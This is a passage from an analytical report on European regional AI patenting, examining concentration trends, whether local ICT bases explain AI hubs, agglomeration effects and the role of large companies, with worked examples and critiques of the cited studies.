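Most published rankings add up patents over decades, so a region's total never falls and its oldest patents count as much as its newest. According to Evgenidis and colleagues, Stockholm had 1,550 AI patents in 2021 and Île-de-France had 1,018, but Île-de-France had 7,839 more than Stockholm over the whole period from 2003 to 2021. If both regions kept patenting at their 2021 rates, Stockholm would need almost 15 years to overtake Île-de-France in the cumulative ranking.

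Some economists give old patents less weight by depreciating them. D'Alessandro and colleagues map each region's stock of AI patents for 2014 to 2017. Their formula divides the previous period's stock by 1.15 and adds the new patents. Each period lasts four years, so 87% of the old stock remains after four years, compared with 57% if they divided by 1.15 every year. The map is therefore still close to a cumulative count.

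Counts for separate years or short periods show change much better. D'Alessandro and colleagues have such data, covering nine four-year periods up to 2021, but they use them to study how AI affects other patenting. The most useful published figures are in the table by Evgenidis and colleagues, which has a separate column for 2021.

### The leading regions in 2021

The three largest regions had a smaller share of AI patents in 2021 than over the whole period. Île-de-France, Oberbayern and Stockholm were the largest over the whole period, with 31% of the patents. Stockholm, Oberbayern and Noord-Brabant were the largest in 2021, with 27% of that year's 14,930, and Île-de-France was fourth.

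| Region | Share, 2003–2021 | Share, 2021 | 2021 count compared with annual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Île-de-France | 11.6% | 6.8% | −20% |
| Oberbayern | 11.6% | 9.3% | +10% |
| Stockholm | 7.8% | 10.4% | +80% |
| Noord-Brabant | 7.5% | 7.3% | +33% |
| Helsinki-Uusimaa | 4.1% | 3.8% | +28% |
| The other 15 listed regions | 21.6% | 20.9% | +32% |
| All unlisted regions | 35.8% | 41.4% | +57% |
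| Total | 100% | 100% | +36% |

The top three regions' share in a single year can fairly be compared with the top three's share of the 19-year total. When regions take turns at the top, adding the years together makes patenting look less concentrated than it was in each year. If region A has 50% of the patents and region B 20% in one year, and they swap places the next, each has only 35% of the two-year total. The top three's yearly share must therefore have averaged at least 31%, and 2021 was below that average.

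The Herfindahl index also suggests that concentration was lower in 2021 than over the whole period. The listed regions alone give a value of 0.034 for 2021. If no unlisted region had more than 300 AI patents that year, which seems a safe assumption, the full index was at most 0.043. The range for the whole period is 0.044 to 0.048. These values are equivalent to 23 to 29 equal-sized regions in 2021 and 21 to 23 over the whole period.

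This evidence does not establish a steady decline. The top three's share could have risen until 2012 and then fallen, or 2021 could have been an unusual year. The published table has no column for 2003 or any other single year.

The combined share of the twenty listed regions fell from 64% to 59%, a drop of 5.5 percentage points, and Île-de-France alone lost 4.8 points. Its patent count in 2021 was a fifth below its average, while the European total was more than a third above average. The decline in Paris may be real, but Rhône-Alpes, the only other French region on the list, was also below its average, which could point to a problem with the French data. For example, Evgenidis and colleagues excluded patents without an English abstract, which may have removed more French patents in 2021 than in earlier years.

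Stockholm's rise is also uncertain. Telecoms companies filed many 5G patents in the years before 2021, and the broad filter may have labelled some of them as AI. Applying a narrower filter to the same years would show whether Stockholm still overtakes Île-de-France.

### The bias in following a fixed list

The fall from 64% to 59% is weaker evidence than the fall in the top three's share, because the twenty regions were chosen by their totals over the whole period. A region that started late and grew quickly could be among the top twenty in 2021 without being on the list. The actual top twenty that year therefore had a share of at least 59%.

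Five of the listed regions each had fewer than 175 AI patents in 2021: Rhône-Alpes, Lake Geneva, Inner London – West, Berkshire and Berlin. Together they had 698. If five unlisted regions had 200 each, they would replace these five in the top twenty, and the top twenty's share would be 61%.

The same bias can affect the early years. If some of the leading regions of 2003 later dropped out of the top twenty, the list would also hold less than its average share in 2003. Its share would then rise and fall over the period, even if patenting was equally concentrated throughout. Choosing the list on 2021 counts and looking backwards would instead make the leaders seem to have been pulling ahead, because it would overrepresent regions that had recently grown.

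To avoid this, researchers can re-rank the regions in each period and report the share held by that period's top twenty. Periods of four or five years work better than single years, because one company's burst of filings can push a small region up the ranking for a year. A fixed list is still useful for tracking particular regions.

### Whether more regions are patenting

Evgenidis and colleagues find that Spain and Finland substantially increased their AI patenting and narrowed the gap with Germany and France. They show this on maps and give no national totals, but their table allows a partial check for Finland. Helsinki's share was slightly lower in 2021 than over the whole period, while West Finland's was higher, at 1.5% compared with 1.0%. West Finland's count was also double its annual average, so at least some of Finland's growth took place outside the capital.

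No Spanish region is among the twenty listed, so Spain's patents all fall in the unlisted regions' share, which was 36% over the whole period and 41% in 2021. The higher share in 2021 suggests patenting spread beyond the established hubs. It doesn't show how many regions had their first AI patents, since the unlisted regions that grew may all have had some already.

Buarque and colleagues' maps show many more regions with AI patents in 2013 than in 1988. They also found that the annual number of patents jumped in the early 1990s, and that both the number and its growth rate increased around 2010. They suggest that AI may have reached a critical mass across time and regions.

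However, both maps show accumulated counts. The first AI patents in the study date from 1987, so the earlier map covers two years of AI patenting and the later one covers 27. Once a region has one patent, it stays on the map, so the map would fill up over time even if the chance of a patent coming from each region never changed.

A fair comparison would use the same number of patents from each period. Suppose a study finds 200 AI patents in 60 regions in an early period and 2,000 in 130 regions in a later one. A researcher could draw 200 of the later patents at random, count the regions they come from, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the average was about 60, the larger number of patents would explain the larger number of regions, whereas an average of 80 would show that patenting had spread.

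### Why firms can concentrate while regions spread

Evidence on companies seems to contradict the regional figures. In *The determinants of AI innovation across European firms*, Igna and Venturini conclude that Europe's leading AI patenters increased their technological lead. They studied 409 companies with AI patents at the EPO between 1995 and 2016, and estimated how a company's new AI patents depend on its existing stock of AI and ICT patents. They calculate that a gap of one unit between two companies' stocks would grow to three units after ten years.

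This result concerns the absolute gap and comes from a statistical model rather than from measuring the leaders' share of patents. In the model, a 1% larger patent stock goes with about 0.72% more new patents. A company with twice its rival's stock would produce about 1.65 times as many new patents, other things being equal. Suppose company A has 200 patents and company B has 100. If B adds 100, A would add about 165. A's lead would grow from 100 to 165 patents, but its share of the two companies' patents would fall from 67% to 65%.

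Some of their other results support a growing advantage at the top. Leaving out the ten most prolific companies halved the estimated effect of past AI patents, which suggests that the leaders benefit most from experience. They also left out Siemens, which by their definition holds about a quarter of AI patents at the EPO, because they could not reliably match its patents to the accounts of its many subsidiaries.

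But companies that had been patenting AI for longer produced fewer new AI patents than more recent entrants, other things being equal. Igna and Venturini think this is because newer AI techniques made older expertise obsolete. The effect of past AI patents on new ones also fell from about 0.7 to 0.13 when they used another method of accounting for permanent differences between companies. Much of the leaders' success may therefore come from lasting strengths, such as size or good management, rather than from past patenting leading to more patenting.

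The leading companies may still have gained share. Lotti and Nobile find that older, larger companies increasingly drive European patenting in general. Patenting could spread across more regions even as these companies gain share, because a large company can have laboratories in many places. For example, a hypothetical company could open laboratories in Valencia and Tampere.

| AI patents | Earlier | Later |
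|---|---|---|
| Company X, Munich | 40 | 25 |
| Company X, Valencia and Tampere | 0 | 25 |
| Other companies, Munich | 20 | 20 |
| Other companies, elsewhere | 40 | 30 |
| **Company X's share** | **40%** | **50%** |
| **Munich's share** | **60%** | **45%** |

Patenting can become more concentrated among companies while becoming less concentrated among regions, for example if the leading company's share rises ten points while the leading region's falls 15. A takeover can have a similar effect, since buying a rival in another region raises the buyer's share without moving any inventors. Regional concentration can also rise while company concentration falls, if hundreds of start-ups gather in one city and take business from a dominant company elsewhere.

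The result for Munich depends on counting patents by inventor address. If company X has its head office there and the study counts by applicant, all 50 of its later patents are credited to Munich. The city's share then rises from 60% to 70%, assuming the other companies file from the places where they invent. Counting by applicant can therefore make the growth of a large company look like the growth of a region.

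### Where the regional data end

The published regional series for Europe stop between 2013 and 2021. Buarque and colleagues (2019) ended their data in 2013 to avoid incomplete recent years. Buarque, Casas and colleagues published their study in June 2026, but its patent data end in 2019. In their summary, they call their regional mapping "a snapshot of a fast-moving target". Evgenidis and colleagues and D'Alessandro and colleagues have data up to 2021. The data from Santarlasci and colleagues reach 2023 but give locations only by country.

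Patenting of generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code, has grown rapidly since then. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts about 14,000 new patent families worldwide in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. The total for 2024 and 2025 is higher than for the previous ten years combined. Because of the delay before publication, most of the families published in 2025 date from 2023 and 2024, well after the regional series end.

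From 2023 to 2025, the number of generative AI patent families grew by an average of 85% a year in Germany, 69% in the United Kingdom and 124% in Switzerland. WIPO does not break these figures down by region, so the new patents could be coming from the old hubs or from elsewhere. Generative AI made up only 8.7% of the AI patent families published worldwide in 2025, so its growth alone might not change the regional ranking for AI as a whole.

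A single company can change such figures substantially, as happened in Japan. Japan's generative AI families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, and it overtook South Korea, largely because the technology investor SoftBank had nearly 3,000 families published. A European region is much smaller than Japan, so a far smaller burst of filings could transform its position. Bosch, based near Stuttgart, is the only European company among the 25 largest owners of generative AI patents, with 368 families. The whole Stuttgart region had 460 AI patents of all kinds in 2021 in the data of Evgenidis and colleagues, although they counted applications to only one office.

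Researchers could now extend the regional series. If they downloaded EPO data at the end of 2026 and left out the last three priority years, which would still be incomplete, they would have figures up to 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

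## Testing whether a local ICT base explains the pattern

The most common explanation for Europe's AI hubs is that they were already strong in information and communication technologies (ICT). Most AI patents concern computing, so regions with experienced programmers, chip designers and telecoms engineers had a head start. This is plausible but hard to test, because AI is a branch of computing, so a region with AI patents will almost certainly have computing patents too.

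### Why regions move into nearby technologies

The explanation comes from evolutionary economic geography, which studies how regional economies develop out of their own past. On this view, inventors mostly recombine things they already know, and they tend to search among technologies they understand and people they can easily meet. A region can therefore enter a technology more easily when it is close to the region's existing ones. If its engineers already make medical scanners, it can start patenting AI tumour detectors by adding a few machine-learning specialists, whereas a region that makes paint would have to build up almost everything it needed.

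Li and Neffke trace the idea to the urban theorist Jane Jacobs, who wrote in 1969 that cities grow by "adding new work to old". Hidalgo and Balland (2018), in *The Principle of Relatedness*, treat it as an established fact about which products, industries, occupations and technologies places gain and lose. Buarque and colleagues apply it to AI, arguing that a region's ability to enter the field depends largely on its existing capabilities, such as computing.

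Regions sometimes do very new things, so closeness to existing work cannot be the full explanation. *The role of localised, recombinant and anticipated technological change in European regions* (2021) maps the specialisations of 198 regions from 1986 to 2010 and adds two influences: combining unrelated technologies and anticipating where related fields are heading.

The argument also holds only if ICT knowledge is local. If an engineer in Burgas could use Munich's know-how as easily as an engineer in Munich can, a local base would make no difference. A map of AI patents cannot show whether this knowledge is local. In the online magazine Regions, Buarque, Casas and colleagues correctly describe the clustering of AI patents as consistent with evolutionary economic geography, but several other explanations predict the same clusters.

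### Relatedness density

To test the argument, researchers need to measure how close a technology is to what a region already does. They usually use relatedness density, which they calculate in four steps.

1. **Count co-occurrences.** They count how many patents carry both of two CPC codes.
2. **Normalise.** Common codes appear together often just because they are common, so researchers divide the count by the number expected by chance. The result is the proximity of the two codes.
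3. **List the region's specialisations.** These are usually the technologies in which its RTA is at least 1.
4. **Calculate the percentage.** They add up the proximities between the technology and the region's specialisations, and divide by the sum of its proximities to all other technologies.

The second step can change which technologies look close. Suppose a database has 10,000 patents, 200 of which have the machine-learning code G06N. The general data-processing code, G06F, is on 2,000 patents, 60 of which also have G06N. The image-processing code, G06T, is on 500 patents, 40 of which also have G06N.

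| Code | Patents shared with G06N | Expected by chance | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| G06F, data processing | 60 | 200 × 2,000 / 10,000 = 40 | 1.5 |
| G06T, image processing | 40 | 200 × 500 / 10,000 = 10 | 4 |

Image processing is the closer neighbour, even though it shares fewer patents with machine learning.

For the last step, if AI has ten related technologies, all equally close to it, a region that specialises in five of them has a relatedness density for AI of 50%. If five of the ten instead had a proximity of 4 and the other five 1.5, their proximities would total 27.5. A region specialised in the five closer technologies would have a density of 20 / 27.5, or 73%, and a region specialised in the other five would have 27%.

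This percentage treats a region that barely specialises in image processing the same as one with thousands of image-processing patents, but the difference seems to matter. Li and Neffke compared two versions of density for industries in American cities, one based on the number of related industries in a city and the other on the size of those industries. When they put both into the same model, only the size-based version was reliably associated with larger and faster-growing industries. If the same holds for patents, the size of a region's ICT base should predict AI patenting better than the number of ICT fields in which it specialises.

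### What the regional studies find

The main test for Europe is by Xiao and Boschma (2022), who used patent data for 233 regions from 1994 to 2017 in *The emergence of artificial intelligence in European regions*. They report that ICT is a major and growing source of the knowledge behind AI, and that a regional ICT base is highly relevant to whether a region develops AI inventions. They find this effect is stronger in regions that have recently caught up in AI.

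The explanation depends on the second result. The first concerns technologies rather than places, and would hold even if every AI inventor learned about ICT from abroad. The third means that a local ICT base explains how regions enter AI better than it explains why Paris and Munich lead. If a given amount of ICT knowledge helps latecomers most, it should, other things being equal, narrow the gap between them and the hubs. The hubs could still stay ahead because they have so much more ICT knowledge.

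The 2019 study by Buarque and colleagues provides simpler evidence. It reports each region's share of patents in the twelve codes, mainly for computing, where AI patents are most common. The five regions with the most AI patents each have at least five times the average share. The table compares these shares with the regions' shares of AI patents.

| Region | Share of patents in the twelve codes | Share of AI patents |
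|---|---|---|
| Île-de-France | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Oberbayern | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Noord-Brabant | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| Stockholm | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Stuttgart | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Helsinki-Uusimaa | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Mittelfranken | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| All 22 listed regions | 51% | 39% |
| Average of 230 regions | 0.43% | 0.43% |

The 22 leading AI regions hold about half of the patents in these codes, compared with 39% of AI patents. Even if the 39% is too low because some AI patents were never assigned to a region, the ICT base is concentrated enough to account for AI's concentration.

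Size explains part of this. Across the 22 regions, AI patents have a correlation of 0.87 with the share of the twelve codes and 0.78 with all other patents. Without Île-de-France and Oberbayern, the correlations fall to 0.59 and 0.50. Computing therefore predicts AI patents somewhat better than size alone, but the gap is small and the table leaves out all the regions with little AI.

Stockholm, Helsinki and Noord-Brabant fit the ICT explanation poorly, since their shares of AI patents are less than half their shares of patents in the twelve codes. All three do much better in the later count by Evgenidis and colleagues. Supporters of the explanation could say that these regions turned their existing strengths towards AI after 2013, as the theory predicts. But if that study's broad filter mislabelled ordinary telecoms patents as AI, the ICT base would only appear to explain AI patenting, because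 the study would have counted the same kind of patent as both ICT and AI.

### How much of the link is true by definition

The simplest form of this problem arises when AI patents count towards the ICT base, because they can then raise the density used to predict AI patenting. Suppose 1% of European patents concern image processing. A region has 1,000 patents, including eight ordinary image-processing patents and four AI patents that also have the image-processing code. With the AI patents included, the region's RTA in image processing is 1.2, so it counts as specialised. Without them, the RTA is about 0.8, and it does not. If image processing is one of ten equally related technologies and the region specialises in four of the other nine, its density for AI is 50% with the AI patents and 40% without them.

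Li and Neffke avoid this sort of circularity by leaving each industry out of its own density. AI has no code of its own, so researchers have to remove AI patents from every code assigned to those patents.

Removing AI patents from the ICT count does not help if the filter misclassifies patents. A narrow filter leaves some AI patents in the ICT count, which makes regions with a lot of AI look as if they also have a lot of ICT. A broad filter moves ordinary ICT patents into the AI count, so regions with a lot of ICT look as if they have a lot of AI. These errors are another reason to repeat the analysis with a second filter.

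A second precaution is to measure the ICT base some years before the AI patents. This lag reduces the risk that AI work is expanding the ICT base instead of the other way round. But regional strengths last for decades. A region with many AI patents in 2010 probably had some in 2005, and if those counted as ICT, the earlier ICT measure would still include AI patents. Lags work best for regions with no AI patents at the start, where researchers can test whether a larger ICT base makes a first AI patent more likely.

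Citations show more directly where the knowledge came from. If a Stockholm AI patent cites three earlier ICT patents from Stockholm, its inventors probably built on local work. But AI patents would cite computing patents anyway, since examiners look for earlier inventions in the same codes. A useful test would compare AI patents with non-AI computing patents from the same region and year. The local ICT base would matter especially for AI only if the AI patents cited local ICT work more often than the others did.

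The abstract of Xiao and Boschma's study gives the direction of the effects, but not their size or how the team separated AI patents from ICT patents. The objection depends on that separation, so their second result alone is not enough to answer it.

In the 2019 data, at least, double counting can explain little. There were only 5,312 AI patents, while the twelve codes probably contain more than 100,000 patents, judging by Christ's count of almost 5,000 European computing applications a year in the early 2000s. Taking out the AI patents would hardly change the regions' shares. But an AI patent on recognising faces is also an image-processing patent, so it is unsurprising that it comes from a region strong in image processing. It would be more informative to know why some ICT regions moved into AI while others with the same base did not.

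### A test on companies

The best-documented test of the link in Europe, by Igna and Venturini, compares companies instead of regions. They took two of the precautions: they removed patents in AI classes from their ICT count, so no patent belongs to both groups, and they measured ICT patents one year before AI patents. That lag is short, since a single research project can produce filings over several years.

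They first looked at 20,192 companies that had applied for AI or ICT patents at the EPO between 1995 and 2016. Of the 625 with AI patents, 445 (71%) also had ICT patents. Dividing the totals in the data gives the 445 an average of 257 ICT patents each, compared with about five for companies that patented only in ICT. But the other 180 companies with AI patents had no ICT patents, so these were not a precondition for patenting in AI.

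Companies with ICT patents were also more likely to file an AI patent the following year. In Igna and Venturini's data, at most one company in 225 filed an AI patent in an average year. Their coefficient would raise a yearly chance of 0.4% to about 1.3%, a threefold increase. They describe the effect as a 0.4 higher probability, but the 0.4 is a probit coefficient, which shifts an underlying score and not the probability itself.

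They then asked what makes companies with AI patents more productive, using a sample of 409 companies that excluded Siemens. The table converts their coefficients into the percentage increase in AI patents associated with doubling a company's own ICT patents or those of nearby businesses. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Companies included | Own ICT, 1995–2016 | Nearby ICT, 1995–2016 | Own ICT, 2009–2016 | Nearby ICT, 2009–2016 |
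|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 409 | 6% | 5% | 14% | 6% |
| Without ICT producers | 1% (n.s.) | 5% | 12% | 3% (n.s.) |
| Without the top AI applicant | 7% | 2% (n.s.) | 16% | 2% (n.s.) |
| Without the top ten | 8% | 1% (n.s.) | 16% | 2% (n.s.) |

A company's own ICT knowledge is associated with more AI patents in almost every version of the analysis, and the link is stronger in the later years. The effect of nearby companies' ICT knowledge is much less robust, since it loses statistical significance when a single company is dropped from the sample. On this evidence, ICT knowledge leads to AI patents mainly within the same company. A region may have AI patents because its ICT companies moved into AI, with little benefit to other companies nearby.

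The kind of ICT also matters. Over the whole period, companies with more patents in networks, high-speed computing, or imaging and sound produced more AI patents, other things being equal, while those with more patents in measurement and sensors produced fewer. If large companies simply patented more of everything, all four effects should have been positive. From 2009, AI patenting was most strongly linked to patents in cognition, imaging and sound, the ICT group closest to AI. This link could reflect real relatedness between the technologies, or AI patents that the filter missed and left in the ICT count.

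The company data partly support Xiao and Boschma's finding about latecomers. Among the 128 companies that first filed for AI patents in 2009 or later, ICT patents were associated with more AI patents, while earlier AI patents had no significant effect. Newcomers seem to rely on ICT because they have little AI experience. However, the ICT effect was no larger for them than for all 409 companies in the same years.

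### Common causes

A large electronics company can produce both a region's ICT base and its AI patents. Suppose a region has 1,000 ICT patents and 100 AI patents, and one company holds 900 of the ICT patents and 95 of the AI patents. Without that company, the region would have only 100 ICT patents and five AI patents, and would not be a hub. If the company's founders had settled in another city, both sets of patents would be there instead.

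Even if the company is counted as the local ICT base, comparing the region's other firms with similar firms elsewhere would help test whether its knowledge spreads. If ICT knowledge spreads locally, start-ups and smaller firms in the region should also patent more AI than their counterparts elsewhere. If it stays inside the company, they should have no such lead, and the region's position depends on one employer's decisions.

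Using ICT patents from an earlier period does not separate these explanations, because the large company was there then too. A better test would remove each region's largest applicant and check whether the remaining ICT patents still predict the remaining AI patents. Researchers could also test whether the large company's ICT patents predict the AI patents of other firms. A positive result would be good evidence that knowledge spreads, although a strong local university could still explain both the ICT and the AI patents.

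Wealth, universities and a skilled workforce can raise patenting in many fields, including both ICT and AI. Researchers can account for the factors that stay constant by checking whether AI patenting in a region rises after its ICT base grows. They can also run the same regression with an unrelated field, such as pharmaceuticals, in place of ICT. If pharmaceutical patents predicted AI patents just as well, the ICT result would probably reflect a region's general capacity to innovate.

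### How well relatedness predicts change

Even where relatedness is real, it may predict less than is often assumed. Li and Neffke tested it on 415 industries in 927 American cities, checking every prediction on data they had not used to build the model. When predicting an industry's size, 88% of their versions of the model beat the typical result from randomly generated links between industries, compared with 78% when predicting growth between 2011 and 2019.

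Adding relatedness improved the model's fit modestly. A simple model using only the city's size and the industry's national size explained 67% of the variation in local employment, and the two preferred versions with relatedness explained between 71% and 73%. For growth, the simple model explained 6% and the versions with relatedness about 7%.

Li and Neffke also tried to use relatedness to identify industries likely to grow in a city. They looked for industries that were much smaller there than relatedness predicted, and counted how many went from under a quarter of their expected share of local employment in 2011 to above it in 2019. Among the most promising candidates, 3.36% did so, compared with 2.68% of all cases. They suggest that an industry that is small despite a good fit probably faces an obstacle missing from the data.

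Relatedness also predicted the location of public services and of industries based on natural resources. Local know-how can hardly be the main reason for a mine's location, so relatedness must partly reflect other things, such as geology or a city's role as a regional capital. A link between ICT and AI patents therefore does not prove that knowledge passed from one to the other.

If these results carry over from American jobs to European patents, a region's ICT base will be a good predictor of how much AI patenting it has now, but a much weaker predictor of how fast that patenting will grow. Stockholm and Helsinki before 2013, with strong ICT and few AI patents under the narrow filter, would be typical cases of regions whose ICT base was a good fit for AI but had not yet led to much AI patenting.

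### Knowledge from other regions

A region with little ICT may be able to draw on knowledge from elsewhere. Chen and Wu (2025) studied this in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Regional Technological Domains*, using patents from China and the United States. They find that AI relatedness, both inside and outside a region, is associated with more integration of AI into the region's technologies. Relatedness outside the region can also reduce the effect of lacking it inside. They measure how far AI enters a region's other fields, not how many AI patents the region produces.

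*The network advantage* (2026) studies AI patenting itself, in Chinese provinces from 2006 to 2020, and links it to scientific knowledge from other regions. It counts patents by the applicant's region, so some of the apparent flow of knowledge between provinces could come from a company's own laboratories in another province.

Citations between countries suggest that outside knowledge cannot easily replace a local ICT base. Santarlasci and colleagues used a gravity model, which estimates how flows between two places depend on their characteristics and the distance between them. They found that cross-border citations among AI patents depended mainly on technological capability and specialisation, and less on geography and institutions. Shared EU membership did not significantly increase these citations. Distance is thus a smaller barrier than the local version of the argument implies, but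 countries with little capability of their own take part less in the exchange of knowledge.

Researchers could compare European regions that have a small ICT base and whose inventors often share patents with inventors in Munich or Paris with similar regions whose inventors rarely do. If the connected regions later filed more AI patents than the others without a co-inventor from a hub, outside links would be making up for part of their small ICT base.

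## Testing agglomeration, large firms and public research money

A strong ICT base could lead to AI patents because firms gain from being near one another, because one large company does most of the inventing, or because a government pays for the research. These explanations predict different patterns in who patents in a hub and what happens when a company shrinks, so evidence on firms, inventors and budgets can partly distinguish them.

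### How agglomeration would work

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall gave three reasons why firms in the same trade gather in one place: they share specialist workers, they share suppliers, and knowledge passes between their people.

Sharing workers helps because companies have good and bad years at different times. Suppose two companies each need 150 machine-learning engineers in a good year and 50 in a bad one. A company alone in a region with 100 engineers is 50 short in a good year and has 50 too many in a bad one. If both companies are in one region with 200 engineers, and one has a good year while the other has a bad one, together they need exactly 200. Engineers also have more reason to join a risky start-up if other employers are nearby.

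Shared suppliers might include chip designers, test tracks for driverless cars and patent lawyers who understand neural networks. These suppliers need enough customers, so they tend to open where customers already are. They are probably the weakest reason for AI companies to cluster, because companies can rent computing power from anywhere.

Knowledge passes between people when engineers change jobs, meet at events or talk to former colleagues. The effect should fade quickly with distance.

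| Source of advantage | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workers | Engineers change employers without leaving the region | Follow inventors' names from one local applicant to another |
| Shared suppliers | Small firms gain most, because large firms can do specialist work themselves | Compare small firms in hubs with similar small firms elsewhere |
| Knowledge passing between people | Nearby inventions help much more than distant ones | Check whether AI patents cite local work more often than comparable patents do |

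Agglomeration, large firms and public research money would each lead to more patents per engineer in hubs, but so would the best engineers simply moving there. If they move to Munich, for example, output per engineer will be high there even if Munich adds nothing to their work. Comparing the same inventors' output before and after a move would help separate this effect from the other three.

Crowding also has drawbacks. Rents and salaries rise, companies poach each other's staff, and secrets leak to competitors. At some point an extra firm may do its neighbours more harm than good.

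### AI start-ups and AI patents gather in different places

The most direct European test of agglomeration in AI concerns start-ups. Vásquez, Sandulli and Gallego, in *Technological agglomerations and the emergence of artificial intelligence start-up ecosystems in Europe*, collected data on 4,854 AI start-ups founded between 2012 and 2021. The data cover the regions of seven countries (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), although the abstract refers to seven European regions. Ten regions have 61% of the start-ups, and the table shows six of those regions.

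| Region | AI start-ups | AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| London | 1,155 | 11 |
| Île-de-France | 336 | 27 |
| North Holland | 336 | 27 |
| Berlin | 200 | 4 |
| Bavaria | 136 | 125 |
| Zurich | 117 | 22 |

London has more than eight times as many start-ups as Bavaria but less than a tenth as many patents. Across all ten regions, the correlation between start-ups and patents is slightly negative, at −0.16. The patent counts are small because they include only international applications with AI as their main subject. They also assign patents by the applicant's address. North Holland has 82% of the Dutch patents in this study, whereas counts by inventor put Noord-Brabant far ahead. Philips probably explains the difference, since it has its head office in Amsterdam and much of its research in Eindhoven.

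Vásquez and colleagues then tested what predicts the number of new AI start-ups in a region each year, after allowing for permanent differences between regions. Outside the ten hubs, each additional active AI start-up was associated with about 3% more new ones, and each additional AI patent with about 2% more. Inside the hubs, the effect of existing start-ups nearly disappeared and patents had no significant effect. Instead, more start-ups appeared when a region had larger shares of jobs in manufacturing and IT.

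Vásquez and colleagues attribute this to the risks founders face. Early on, nobody knows which techniques will work, so founders gain from being near other AI firms. Later, the harder problem is finding customers, which other industries can provide. On this account, agglomeration within AI helps a region get started but does not explain why the largest hubs keep growing.

The account is plausible, but the statistics behind it have serious weaknesses. The count of active start-ups appears to include those founded in the same year, so the number of new start-ups is partly used to predict itself. This overlap inflates the effect most in small regions, where a few new firms make up much of the total.

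The evidence for a saturation point is also hard to interpret. The model includes the number of start-ups and its square, with coefficients of 0.004 and −0.001 for all regions together. With these coefficients, the effect would turn negative at 0.004 / (2 × 0.001), or two start-ups. That is implausible when London has more than a thousand, so the published coefficient for the squared term must reflect rounding or a different scale. The returns may well diminish, but the saturation point can't be worked out from the published coefficients.

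The results for the hubs come from only ten regions. They imply that a manufacturing employment share one percentage point higher is associated with about a third more AI start-ups, an implausibly large difference. The study provides some evidence for agglomeration in smaller centres, but only weak evidence about the hubs and little about who files AI patents.

### How much Ericsson, Philips, Nokia and Siemens contribute

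The large-firm explanation is easier to test in principle. A researcher would calculate the largest company's share of each region's AI patents. Santarlasci and colleagues' figures allow this for Ireland, where Accenture holds 52% of the AI patents. The main regional studies do not publish such shares for Stockholm, Noord-Brabant, Helsinki or Oberbayern.

The nearest substitute is WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025 Ranking of World's Top 100 Innovation Clusters* (2025), which lists the largest international patent applicant in each cluster. It covers all technologies, not only AI, and does not give the companies' shares. The table below shows these companies alongside the AI patent counts from Evgenidis and colleagues. The last column gives the share of a region's AI patents that one company would need to hold for the region to drop out of Europe's top ten without it, if other regions'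 counts stayed the same. For example, Stockholm has 16,371 AI patents and would have to lose 83% of them to fall to the level of Lombardia, which is eleventh with 2,803.

| Region | Largest applicant, all technologies | AI patents, 2003–2021 | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberbayern | BMW (Munich) | 24,137 | 88% |
| Stockholm | Ericsson | 16,371 | 83% |
| Noord-Brabant | Philips (Eindhoven) | 15,600 | 82% |
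| Helsinki-Uusimaa | Nokia | 8,475 | 67% |

Helsinki is the most likely of the four to depend on one company for its place, particularly if the broad filter counts ordinary telecoms patents as AI. Munich is the least likely because it has at least two major applicants. BMW leads the region's patenting overall, and Vásquez and colleagues name Siemens among the large companies that own many of the AI patents.

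A company could still make a large difference with less than 80% of a region's AI patents. If Ericsson held half of Stockholm's AI patents, excluding them would drop the region from third place to fifth, just behind Helsinki.

A report by the EPO and the European Investment Bank, summarised in Innovation Origins' *SMEs in Europe are lagging behind in the development of digital technologies*, ranks Eindhoven, in Noord-Brabant, as the leading cluster in a group of digital technologies that includes AI. It attributes a significant part of Eindhoven's patent applications to Philips and Signify, Philips's former lighting business.

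Igna and Venturini credit Siemens with about a quarter of AI patents at the EPO for Europe as a whole. That share cannot hold for every definition of AI. A quarter of the 5,312 AI patents in the 2019 study by Buarque and colleagues would be about 1,330. Siemens has its headquarters in Munich and large sites around Nuremberg and Erlangen, but Oberbayern and Mittelfranken together have only 452 of those patents. Even if Siemens held all 452, the other two-thirds of its patents would need to have inventors elsewhere or no assigned region. Igna and Venturini use a much narrower list of patent codes, which is probably weighted towards the kind of work Siemens does. A company's apparent dominance therefore depends on the definition of AI as much as a region's does.

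Counting patents by applicant takes some care because large companies file under several names and through subsidiaries. But a rough count needs only a list of the names used by the twenty or so largest applicants, and it would help explain why a few hubs lead more than another regional ranking would.

### Why a one-company region is different from a cluster

Two regions with the same number of AI patents, say 200 each, can work in completely different ways.

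| | One-company region | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Patents of the largest company | 180 | 10 |
| Patents of 20 smaller companies | 1 each | – |
| Patents of 19 companies of the same size | – | 10 each |
| Equal-sized companies with the same Herfindahl index | 1.2 | 20 |
| Patents left if the largest company closes its laboratories | 20 | 190 |

In the one-company region, engineers have few other employers to move to, suppliers depend on one customer, and most knowledge stays inside the company, so the advantages Marshall described hardly apply. The region's patent count is high because the company is good at inventing and happens to be there.

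A region's position can also change quickly. The Chinese city of Ningde entered the top 100 clusters in 2025 and ranked among the world's top five for innovation relative to population. WIPO attributes this mainly to a surge of patents from one battery maker, CATL. A region could fall similarly if such a company moved its research or started keeping its inventions secret.

The difference is sometimes temporary. A large company trains engineers who later start their own firms, and it may be the first customer for other start-ups. It can also hold a cluster back by outbidding smaller firms for staff. Tracking the share of AI patents held by everyone except the largest applicant would show which is happening.

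### What makes a company patent in AI

In Igna and Venturini's data on 409 companies, size in itself seems to have little effect on AI patenting. Between 2009 and 2016, a company with twice as many employees produced about 4% more AI patents than an otherwise similar one. However, this comparison holds past patents constant, and larger companies usually have more of them. Profit margins, cash reserves and membership of a business group made no significant difference.

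How companies organised their research mattered more, at least over the full period from 1995 to 2016. Doubling the number of inventors per AI patent was associated with 19% more AI patents. Companies whose patents covered a wide range of technologies also filed more AI patents than specialists. Neither effect was significant from 2009 onwards. Among companies that entered AI in those years, those that patented jointly with other organisations filed more.

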